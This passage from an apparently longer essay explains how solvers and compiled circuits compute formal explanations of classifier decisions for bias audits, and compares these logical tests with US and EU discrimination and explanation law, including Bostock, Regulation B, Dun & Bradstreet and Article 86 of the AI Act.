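If a solver can handle the model, an auditor can combine the two approaches. Ignatiev and colleagues take a rule from Anchors or LIME and use the solver to check whether it guarantees the decision. If it does not, they run the deletion algorithm on the whole instance, testing the features outside the rule first to keep as much of the rule as possible. If it does, they run the algorithm on the rule alone to remove anything unnecessary. Both procedures produce a true abductive explanation, which the auditor can use in the tests for bias.

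## Computing the explanations for real classifiers

The bias tests all depend on whether the decision can change while certain features keep their values. We can check this by hand for the admissions formula, but a larger classifier needs a program. The program can translate the classifier into constraints and run a solver for each check, or it can compile the classifier once into a circuit that makes such checks easy.

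### Asking a solver

Suppose we want to know whether a good GPA and being male guarantee Bob's admission. The program gives the solver G and M as facts, together with the condition for rejection, written as a conjunction of clauses:

(¬G ∨ ¬E) ∧ (¬G ∨ ¬M) ∧ (¬G ∨ ¬R)

G and M make the clause ¬G ∨ ¬M false, so no instance satisfies every clause, and {G, M} guarantees admission. If we drop M, the solver can satisfy every clause by making E, M and R false, and it returns Nancy. The deletion algorithm makes one such solver call for each feature.

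These explanations can be computed with a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of clauses. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and that exact explanations of random forests have taken less time to compute than sampled ones.

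Two other kinds of solver also accept numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines clauses with arithmetic, which suits boosted trees because their scores must be added up. An integer-programming solver works with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and these inequalities can represent many neural networks exactly.

Most of the networks in this research consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know that z is between l (negative) and u (positive). Four inequalities describe the unit, using an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

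y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, these force y to equal z. If a is 0, they force y to be 0. Each ReLU gives the solver two cases, and 60 ReLUs give more than 10¹⁸ combinations, although a good solver rules out most of these in large groups. *Slice and Explain* (2026) points out that bounds like l and u can speed up the search. For example, if the bounds show that z is never negative, the unit has only one case.

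The choice of encoding can matter a great deal. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that computing explanations with a SAT encoding took hours, so it also tries an SMT encoding.

### Compiling the classifier into a circuit

Darwiche and Hirth start from a type of circuit called a Decision-DNNF. In this circuit, the inputs of an and-gate never share a feature, and every or-gate is a choice based on one feature. Take a classifier with three features that follows X if Z is true and Y if Z is false:

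(Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y)

Suppose X, Y and Z are all true of an instance, so the decision is positive. The method finds the complete reason in two steps:

1. Consensus: add to each or-gate a third input, the conjunction of what follows from each side of the choice. The circuit becomes (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Y). This changes no decisions, because if X and Y are both true, the original circuit already gives a positive decision whatever Z is.
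2. Filtering: replace every literal that is false of the instance with 0. Only ¬Z is false, so the circuit becomes (Z ∧ X) ∨ (X ∧ Y).

The result is the complete reason, and its prime implicants give the two abductive explanations, {X, Z} and {X, Y}. Without the consensus step, filtering would leave only X ∧ Z, so we would miss {X, Y}.

A prime implicant cover can leave out redundant prime implicants such as X ∧ Y, so a method based on one may also report only {X, Z}. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the 2018 algorithm for listing PI-explanations has this flaw.

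The missing explanation can cause a false positive or a false negative when we check for bias. If Z is the protected feature, the decision looks biased because the only reported explanation contains Z, but the decision is unbiased because {X, Y} guarantees it without Z. If Y is the protected feature, the reported explanation doesn't contain it, so we miss the proof that the classifier is biased.

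Consensus and filtering each process every gate once, so their running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. The bias check is just as fast because it evaluates the filtered circuit only once. After filtering, each feature appears with only one sign, so making a literal true can never turn the output from 1 to 0. To test the decision, we set all the unprotected literals to 1 and all the protected ones to 0. If the output is 1, no change to the protected features can make it 0, and the decision is unbiased. With Z protected, the example gives (0 ∧ 1) ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1.

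We can also check in linear time whether a particular feature value is necessary for the decision. Listing all the explanations can still take exponential time, because there may be exponentially many.

The difficulty with this route is building the circuit. Linear time is still slow if the circuit is enormous, and its size can depend on the order in which it tests the features. For example, a rule might accept an applicant who has both features of at least one of ten pairs. An ordered decision diagram for this rule, which is easy to turn into a Decision-DNNF, needs 22 nodes if it tests the two features of each pair together. It needs 2,048 if it tests one feature from every pair before any of their partners. For some functions, every order gives a very large diagram. Compilation is therefore most useful when an auditor wants to examine many decisions by the same classifier and the circuit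 is of manageable size.

### Trees, lists and forests

Explaining a decision tree's decisions requires neither a solver nor compilation. Suppose a tree for the admissions rule tests GPA, exam, sex and hometown in that order, and stops as soon as the decision is determined. Two paths end in rejection. The first requires a poor GPA, and the second requires a good GPA and none of the other three features. Bob differs from the first path only in GPA, and from the second in sex and hometown. These differences, {G} and {M, R}, are Bob's contrastive explanations.

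A program can do the same for any tree. For each path that ends in a different decision, it records the set of features on which the instance fails the path's tests, then discards every set that contains a smaller one. This finds all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time. One abductive explanation is also easy to find, because a set of values guarantees the decision exactly when it conflicts with every path to a different decision.

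Finding all the abductive explanations is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Take 20 yes-or-no features in ten pairs, x₁ and y₁ to x₁₀ and y₁₀. A tree tests x₁, x₂ and so on until it reaches an xᵢ that is false. It then tests yᵢ, and accepts only if yᵢ is true. If every xᵢ is true, it accepts. An instance for which all 20 features are true has ten contrastive explanations, one for each pair, and therefore 1,024 abductive ones, each with one feature from every pair. Another pair would add only two tests to the tree but double the number of abductive explanations.

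A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. Explaining its decisions is NP-hard, even though the list looks as simple as a tree. Suppose all the rules accept, and the list ends with "otherwise, reject". If the rules cover every possible instance, the list accepts everyone and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. A program that could always find an explanation in polynomial time could therefore determine just as quickly whether a list of rules covers every instance, which is a coNP-complete problem.

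The same argument applies to random forests. To turn the list's m rules into a forest, we give each rule its own small tree and add m − 1 trees that always accept. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees accepts exactly when at least one rule applies, so explaining the forest is at least as hard as explaining the list.

Bayesian network classifiers calculate the probability of a class from a diagram of how the features depend on the class and on each other. Marques-Silva includes the simplest kind, naive Bayes, among the classifiers whose explanations can be computed in polynomial time. In a general network, even calculating the probability for one instance can be hard.

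The table summarises the complexity of finding one abductive explanation and gives examples of models that researchers have explained exactly. The examples are not strict limits, and their sizes are measured in different ways.

| Classifier | Finding one explanation | Example of a model explained |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | a tree for images of handwritten digits (2022) |
| Decision list | NP-hard | lists of the size used in practice (2021) |
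| Random forest | NP-hard | 100 trees (2023) |
| Boosted trees | NP-hard | 50 trees per class, three questions deep (2020) |
| Bayesian network | polynomial time for naive Bayes, hard in general | an admissions example with four features (2020) |
| Neural network | NP-hard | 20 to 60 ReLUs, or far more by a disputable standard (2025) |

General rules about a classifier can be harder to check than explanations of single decisions. In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro allow conditions that compare features with each other. For example, a bank might approve anyone with a stable job who has either both debt and good credit or neither. Checking whether such a condition guarantees a decision is easy for a single artificial neuron but coNP-complete for decision diagrams and for networks with several layers. For decision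 diagrams, the difficulty comes from the comparisons, since a condition that only fixes feature values can be checked in linear time.

If a problem is NP-hard, no method can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Existing solvers can take exponential time on some inputs, but NP-hardness does not prove that the problem requires it.

### How far exact methods reach into neural networks

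A single neuron is easy to explain. The admissions rule is one, if we write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

admit if 3G + E + M + R ≥ 4

Bob's total is 5 and can drop by 1 without changing the decision. At worst, freeing his GPA would lower it by 3, freeing his sex or his hometown would lower it by 1 each, and freeing his exam result would not lower it. A program can therefore free the exam result and only one of sex and hometown, which leaves {G, R} or {G, M}.

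In a network with several layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so programs calculate bounds on the neurons' values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, 0, 1 and 1, where the network's scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs guarantee class 2, they let the first vary from 0 to 1 and calculate the range of each neuron in turn. The score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the second and third inputs are enough to guarantee class 2.

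Their method saves time by merging neurons that behave similarly. It gives each merged neuron a range wide enough to cover the originals, so any guarantee for the smaller network also holds for the full one. In the example, the merged network is enough to prove that fixing the second and third inputs guarantees class 2. It is not enough to prove this for the third input alone, because the score ranges, 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, overlap. When that happens, the program looks for a real counterexample, and if it does not find one, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Splitting one neuron off narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which do not overlap, so the third input alone is enough.

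Bassan and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images. Like the other results for large networks below, theirs are distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the decision only against small changes. If v is the instance, c its decision and ε the largest change allowed, a set of features X is sufficient in this sense if:

for all instances x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X and |xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ ε for every other feature j, then κ(x) = c

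The table gives the average time for one explanation. The numbers of weights follow from the layer sizes listed in the paper.

| Images | Weights | ε | Seconds on the full network | Seconds with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 208 | 122 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

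These explanations guarantee the decision within the stated distance, but they may not be minimal. The proof of minimality assumes that the program can settle every question about the full network. Programs that rely on bounds sometimes can't, and an unnecessary pixel may then stay in the explanation.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a stricter standard, counting an explanation as optimal only if there is a counterexample for each feature in it. They report that earlier work achieved this only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They also tried the usual method on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per question. After several hours per image, it had found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was there because the program had run out of time.

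They therefore propose a weaker kind of explanation that sorts features into three groups: those that can safely vary, those for which the program finds a counterexample, and those whose status is unknown. The unknown features stay free while the program tests the rest, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features, the usual method found one counterexample and ran out of time on two features, while the new method found three and left one unknown. The new method also finds counterexamples in the networks with 230,000 ReLUs.

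*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many features at once. Two features may each be safe to free alone but not together, as with Bob's sex and hometown. The program therefore calculates an upper limit on how much freeing each feature could reduce the decision's margin, and frees a group only if these limits add up to less than the margin, much as we did for Bob's total. For one road sign network, it produced explanations with 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for the leading earlier program, VERIX+.

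They also explained a small residual network, ResNet-2B, on which exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per image. On average, the complete procedure freed only 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so the explanation contained more than three quarters of the image. An explanation that large is sound, but it gives a reader little idea of why the network made its decision.

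### What a weaker guarantee means for bias

An explanation that is not minimal can still show that a decision is unbiased, if it contains no protected features and guarantees the decision for every possible value of the features it leaves out. If it does contain a protected feature, that may be only because the solver ran out of time before removing it.

A counterexample is stronger evidence, but it needs one more check if the program let unknown features vary along with sex, because those features might have changed the decision on their own. An auditor can change sex back to its original value, keep the rest of the counterexample the same and run the classifier again. If the decision changes back, the two inputs prove bias, provided that both describe possible people.

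A more serious weakness of distance-restricted explanations is that they can fail to reveal bias. If the network codes women as 0 and men as 1, a small change never turns a woman into a man. Under the single-neuron version of the admissions rule, Nancy's total is 3. If each of her features can change by up to 0.3 while staying between 0 and 1, her total can reach at most 3.9, so she is always rejected. The empty set therefore explains her rejection and contains no protected feature, even though the college would admit her if she were a man.

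The size of these explanations also depends on the distance chosen. Bassan and colleagues found that explanations for the digit network averaged 59 pixels at a distance of 0.007 and 219 pixels at 0.012.

A test of bias makes more sense if it lets the protected features take all their possible values and keeps the unprotected ones fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that their bounds can handle a yes-or-no feature by covering the whole range from 0 to 1. If the bounds guarantee the same decision over that range, the decision is unbiased. If they do not, the problem may be an impossible value, such as a sex of 0.5, so the auditor has to check 0 and 1 separately.

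Probabilistic explanations relax the guarantee in another way, to make explanations shorter. A set of features X is enough if the decision is sufficiently likely among instances that share its values:

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ≥ δ

Suppose all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common and δ is 0.85. The college admits seven of the eight kinds with a good GPA, or 87.5%, so {G} is a probabilistic explanation of Bob's admission. It contains no protected feature, but his admission is biased. As with sampled rules, the explanation does not reveal the bias because it allows exceptions, and the only exception here is Nancy, the applicant who proves the bias.

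These explanations are also harder to search for. The deletion algorithm relies on fixed features never destroying a guarantee, but fixing more features can lower a probability. If we fix Bob's exam result as well as his GPA, the chance of admission falls from 87.5% to 75%, so {G} meets the threshold but {G, E} does not. A program also has to count the exceptions instead of finding one, which is generally harder.

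### Language models

No exact method can yet compute abductive or contrastive explanations for a full-sized language model. Such a model has billions of weights, and it uses many operations that ReLU encodings do not cover. It is also unclear what the features should be. If they are the words of a prompt, freeing one means allowing any other word in its place, and most of the resulting prompts would be nonsense.

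Current research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, has narrower aims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about small circuits extracted from a transformer, such as whether an irrelevant change to the input can affect the circuit's output. It explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds minimal sets of concepts that are sufficient for an image classifier's prediction, but its guarantees require a linear layer, and it leaves transformers to future work. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) draws on formal language theory for simpler models that could make transformers easier to verify, but describes their opacity as a fundamental challenge for certification.

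Exact methods work on some very small text classifiers. Bassan and colleagues took 0.66 seconds to explain one trained on questions about medical safety, with 6.67 features per explanation on average. But they varied the numbers that represent a sentence inside the classifier, not its words. Such a result can show that the decision is stable near one sentence, but not that it would be the same if the sentence mentioned a woman instead of a man.

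## What discrimination law asks of an explanation

If a lender refuses a woman a loan and a solver proves that the lender would have accepted an otherwise identical man, she has strong evidence of bias in the logical sense. Whether she has a legal claim depends on the country, the statute and sometimes the lender's intent. No court has adopted the logical tests, so the parallels drawn below between them and the legal standards are an interpretation.

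### But-for causes

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the traditional but-for test to three cases in which an employer had allegedly dismissed somebody for being gay or transgender. Under this test, sex is a cause of a decision if the decision would have been different had the employee's sex been different. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the Court's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An employer cannot avoid liability by citing another factor that also contributed to the decision.

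The but-for test is close to the test for a biased decision. Sex is a but-for cause exactly when {sex} is a contrastive explanation, and in that case every abductive explanation contains sex. Nancy's sex is a but-for cause of her rejection, even though she would also have been admitted if she had passed the exam.

The but-for test and Darwiche and Hirth's test can give different results when there are several protected features. Suppose an employer rejects all Black applicants and all women. A Black woman's only contrastive explanation is {race, sex}. Changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision, so neither is a but-for cause. Darwiche and Hirth's test changes both and detects the bias. Some US courts have accepted claims based on race and sex in combination, but following the one-at-a-time instruction alone would not detect this case.

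*Bostock* also shows that whether sex is a but-for cause can depend on the choice of features. Suppose an employer dismisses gay employees, and assume for simplicity that everyone is attracted to either men or women. If the employer's records list each person's sex and whom they are attracted to, a man attracted to men loses his job but a woman attracted to men keeps hers, so sex is a but-for cause, as the majority argued. If the records instead list each person's sex and whether they are gay, changing only a gay man's sex gives a lesbian, whom the employer would also dismiss. Justice Samuel Alito argued along these lines in his dissent.

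Recording all three features does not solve the problem, because any two of them determine the third. The explanation {gay} covers both gay men and lesbians, so it strictly subsumes {male, attracted to men} and is the only PI-explanation in Cooper and Bousdira's sense. If sex is the only protected feature, their definition classifies the dismissal as universally fair, but the Court held that such dismissals are unlawful. An auditor can follow the Court by adding sexual orientation to the protected features, but the reason for doing so comes from the ruling, not the logic.

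The logical test also differs from the law in two practical ways. It counts Bob's admission as biased, but Bob has no grounds to sue because he was admitted. And it shows only what the program would have done, while the legal question is what the employer would have done. If a manager reviews each recommendation and often overrules it, proof about the program is only part of the evidence.

### Motivating factors

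If another employer rejects every woman and everyone without a degree, a woman without a degree is in the same position as the unemployed woman whom the bank refused. Her sex is not a but-for cause of her rejection, because the employer would also have rejected a man without a degree.

Congress added a second standard to Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff can now establish an unlawful practice by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the practice. The nearest logical counterpart is a protected feature in at least one abductive explanation, which makes the decision not universally fair. This woman has such an explanation, {woman}, so she probably has a case. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, a court can still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal costs, but it cannot award damages or give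 her the job. In effect, the woman's argument from the bank dispute is used to decide liability under Title VII, and the bank's argument is used to limit the remedy.

Under other statutes, only the bank's argument succeeds. Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 prohibits race discrimination in contracts. As the National Law Review explains, the Supreme Court held in *Comcast* (2020) that a plaintiff under this section must show that race was a but-for cause, and that this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit. If a bank refused all Black applicants and all unemployed applicants, an unemployed Black applicant would lose under this standard, while an employed Black applicant would win.

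Abductive explanations match "motivating" factors less closely than they match but-for causes, because "motivating" refers to the decision-maker's reasons. A program might check for a degree first and reject the woman before it reads her sex. The set {woman} is still an abductive explanation, since the order of the checks doesn't affect which explanations are valid, but it is hard to argue that her sex motivated the rejection. Abductive explanations can also miss a discriminatory motive. If a manager sets a minimum height to keep women out, no abductive explanation of the resulting decisions includes sex.

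### Direct and indirect discrimination

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and generally requires intent. But in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an openly sex-based policy counts as disparate treatment even if the employer means no harm. A classifier that takes sex as an input and bases decisions on it looks like such a policy. It is less clear how a court would treat a model that learned to use sex from a data column that nobody had considered.

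EU law calls the first kind direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. It does not require intent. The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, and the instance that a solver returns, such as a man with the same record as the rejected woman, provides one.

Sometimes no comparable man can exist. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground. The logical definitions of bias give different results in this case. If an employer rejects applicants because they are pregnant, the only abductive explanation is {pregnant}. This explanation covers only women, so the decision is biased under Sonna and Grastien's definition,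 in line with the CJEU's ruling. But the explanation omits sex, and {female} does not guarantee rejection, so the decision is fair under Cooper and Bousdira's definition unless pregnancy is itself a protected feature. The US Congress protected pregnancy in 1978 by including it in Title VII's definition of sex discrimination.

The lists of protected features vary even within one country. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, compares the rules for different loans. Austria's new consumer credit law has a long list that includes nationality, disability, age and property. Mortgages have no special ban, and Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that the general ban, which covers sex and ethnicity, always applies to them. A literal logical test with "property" on the list would flag any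 lender that refuses people because they have no assets. The EU directive behind the consumer credit law avoids this result by allowing different credit terms where objective criteria justify them.

The same consumer credit law bars lenders from basing credit checks on especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. A classifier that complies with this rule automatically passes the logical test for ethnicity, so any remaining problem comes from the other features.

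Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the US, occurs when a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it by a legitimate aim (in the EU) or, for employers under Title VII, by business necessity. Explanations of single decisions do not show such a disadvantage. If the college admits 80% of men and 40% of women under the rule G ∧ E, a woman and a man who both failed the exam get the same explanation, {¬E}. The gap appears only when men's and women's admission rates are compared. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact, and the women's rate here is half the men's.

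An explanation can still help such a claim by showing which criterion to challenge. If many rejected women have {¬E} as an explanation, the exam is the obvious one, and the college has to justify it.

### US disparate-impact rules in 2026

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending in the US, removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), effective July 21, 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

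The change does not end such claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to drop their impact analyses, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. It predicts that fair lending work under ECOA will focus on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination.

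This makes the logical tests more relevant to US lending. A pair of applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions is evidence of disparate treatment, though the bureau may want to know whether anybody at the lender intended it. A proof that no such pair exists would also be more useful to a lender now, even one whose approval rates for men and women differ widely.

### What one true explanation can leave out

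A person who suspects discrimination often has no access to the classifier and must rely on whatever explanation the organisation provides. The table shows, for each of four people, whether the organisation could give a correct explanation that does not mention a protected feature.

| Person | Decision biased? | Abductive | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed woman refused by the bank | yes | no | no | no |
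| Unemployed woman refused by the bank | no | yes, {unemployed} | no | no |
| Nancy, rejected by the college | yes | no | yes, {exam} | yes, Nancy with a pass |
| Woman with none of the college's four features | no | yes, {GPA} | yes, {GPA, exam} | yes, the same woman with a good GPA and a pass |

The third row matters most because advice such as "pass the exam" is correct and helpful but conceals a biased decision. A single abductive explanation cannot do this. It can conceal only a second, discriminatory ground that made no difference to the outcome, as in the second row. A right to one complete abductive explanation would therefore be more useful than a right to one counterfactual for somebody who wants to know whether a decision was biased. Existing duties to explain decisions are less exact than either of these rights.

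### Notices of refusal under US credit law

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The 2026 amendments deal with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, so they do not change the requirements for these notices.

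A contrastive explanation resembles the required notice of the principal reasons for a decision, since it is usually a short list of features without new values. Abductive explanations can be too long for such a notice, and a counterfactual includes new values, which the notice does not require. Any of the three could probably satisfy the rule if it contained all the principal reasons, but none is certain to, because "principal" is not a logical notion.

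A lender that refused an applicant because of her sex would have to list sex in the notice, which would reveal disparate treatment, but few lenders would write that down. If the unemployed woman's notice lists only "employment", a lawyer could argue that her sex was a second principal reason and that the bank had to disclose it. The notice cannot show disparate impact because it contains nothing about other applicants.

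### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment told her little more than that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit, which suggested that its account was wrong.

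The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the firm used. The CJEU added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result.

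That last suggestion is close to an endorsement of counterfactual explanations, but one counterfactual may not be enough. From it, CK might learn that a higher income would have changed the result, but not which other data the firm used. An abductive explanation also leaves out some of the data, because it omits every feature that was unnecessary for the decision, even if the program used it. A contrastive explanation gives neither the full list of data nor the size of the change.

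The requirement to identify the data used may do more to reveal discrimination than the explanation itself. An expert in the Austrian case listed sex, date of birth and address among the data the firm should disclose. If CK knew that a firm had used her sex, she would have a reason to ask what a man with the same record would have scored, though she still would not know whether her sex made a difference. Changing her sex is also a variation in the data, but nothing in the ruling prevents a firm from choosing a different variation that makes it look better.

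A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The ruling disallows an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases. An authority with the actual scoring formula could check for bias by changing the protected features, which the person usually can't do.

EU law also helps claimants because, once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, but that a court could take the employer's refusal to give any information into account. An abductive explanation that includes sex seems strong enough to shift the burden of proof. If every combination of features is possible, such an explanation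 proves that the classifier is biased, though not always that this decision was.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and admission to education, so it would include the system used by the college in the examples if that college were European.

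Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the right is somewhat broader than the GDPR's because it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the result, even if a human makes the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

An amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, and neither does the duty to tell people that an organisation has used such a system on them. Without that notice, many would not know to ask for an explanation.

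The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups, warns that this exemption encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Read literally, the exemption applies to the whole Act, including the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right is therefore probably of little practical use before December 2027, and may remain so for older private systems after that.

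When the requirement does apply, a short abductive explanation would be a reasonable account of a decision's "main elements". Contrastive and counterfactual explanations fit less well, because they can omit some of the grounds for the decision. None of them describes the system's role, such as whether a human could overrule it, so the organisation would have to add that.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues for a demanding reading, under which the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, including discrimination, and to complain about it. The Act's preamble supports this reading by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. On this reading, the bank would have to tell the unemployed woman more than that she is unemployed. The article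 does not specify how many grounds an organisation must disclose, so BEUC wants official guidelines to settle the point.

Even a detailed explanation would not reveal indirect discrimination, but public bodies can obtain more information than individuals can. The July 2026 regulation lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documents about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market. It also allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EDRi objects that this could make using such data routine.

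One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A solver can test whether decisions depend on ethnicity by changing the ethnicity of hypothetical applicants. This requires no real person's data, so a developer could hardly use the permission for that test alone. But measuring whether a lender approves fewer people from one ethnic group requires knowing, or at least estimating, the real applicants' ethnicity.
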